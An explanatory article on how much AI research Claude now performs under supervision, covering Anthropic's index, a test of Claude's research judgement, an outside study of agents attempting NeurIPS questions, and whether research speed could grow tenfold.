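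In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much the work achieved, and the work Claude leads may well be the easiest.

Anthropic also tried to test Claude's judgement. It took records of real research sessions in which a researcher had gone wrong, cut them off before the mistake and asked Claude what to do next. BeInCrypto reports that Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because Anthropic chose only sessions with mistakes, the model had only to improve on a bad decision, and it failed to do so more than a third of the time. The result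 therefore can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers in general. It is better evidence that newer models have improved, if both models were tested on the same sessions.

Outside researchers ran a more demanding test in July. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for the NeurIPS conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

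### Is engineering ahead of judgement?

These results suggest that AI is automating the engineering in AI research before the scientific judgement. Claude does best with a fixed goal and a reliable score. It does worse when it has to decide what a result means or which question is worth answering, and *6/4* reports that models are still clearly worse than people at choosing problems. This fits the history of other technologies, in which people could improve a design by testing it long before they could explain it. It also fits the way developers train these models, since much recent progress has come from rewarding answers that a computer can check. Ord thinks progress may level off where no such check exists.

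But the difference may come partly from the tests. Researchers can measure a program's speed precisely, but they have to ask experts whether a research project was worthwhile, and experts often disagree. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submitted papers, so two rejections are weak evidence of how an agent compares with an ordinary researcher. To find out, someone would have to give people and agents the same open questions and have experts judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

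The line between engineering and judgement may also be less stable than it looks. An engineer who wants to make code faster has to guess which changes are worth trying, which is a modest form of scientific judgement. A model that can easily test a thousand ideas may need less judgement than a person who can test only three. It may also learn judgement from the results, as AlphaZero did in chess. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months suggests that Claude's judgement is improving too. If so, the current split between engineering and judgement may be only a stage in a process that eventually automates both.

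Anthropic argues that AI could keep accelerating research even if Claude never became good at choosing problems. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if choosing problems takes people a tenth of research time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes ten times as fast and then stops accelerating. This is far less than the explosion I. J. Good described, but as Ord points out, a steady tenfold speedup would still produce a decade of progress every year.
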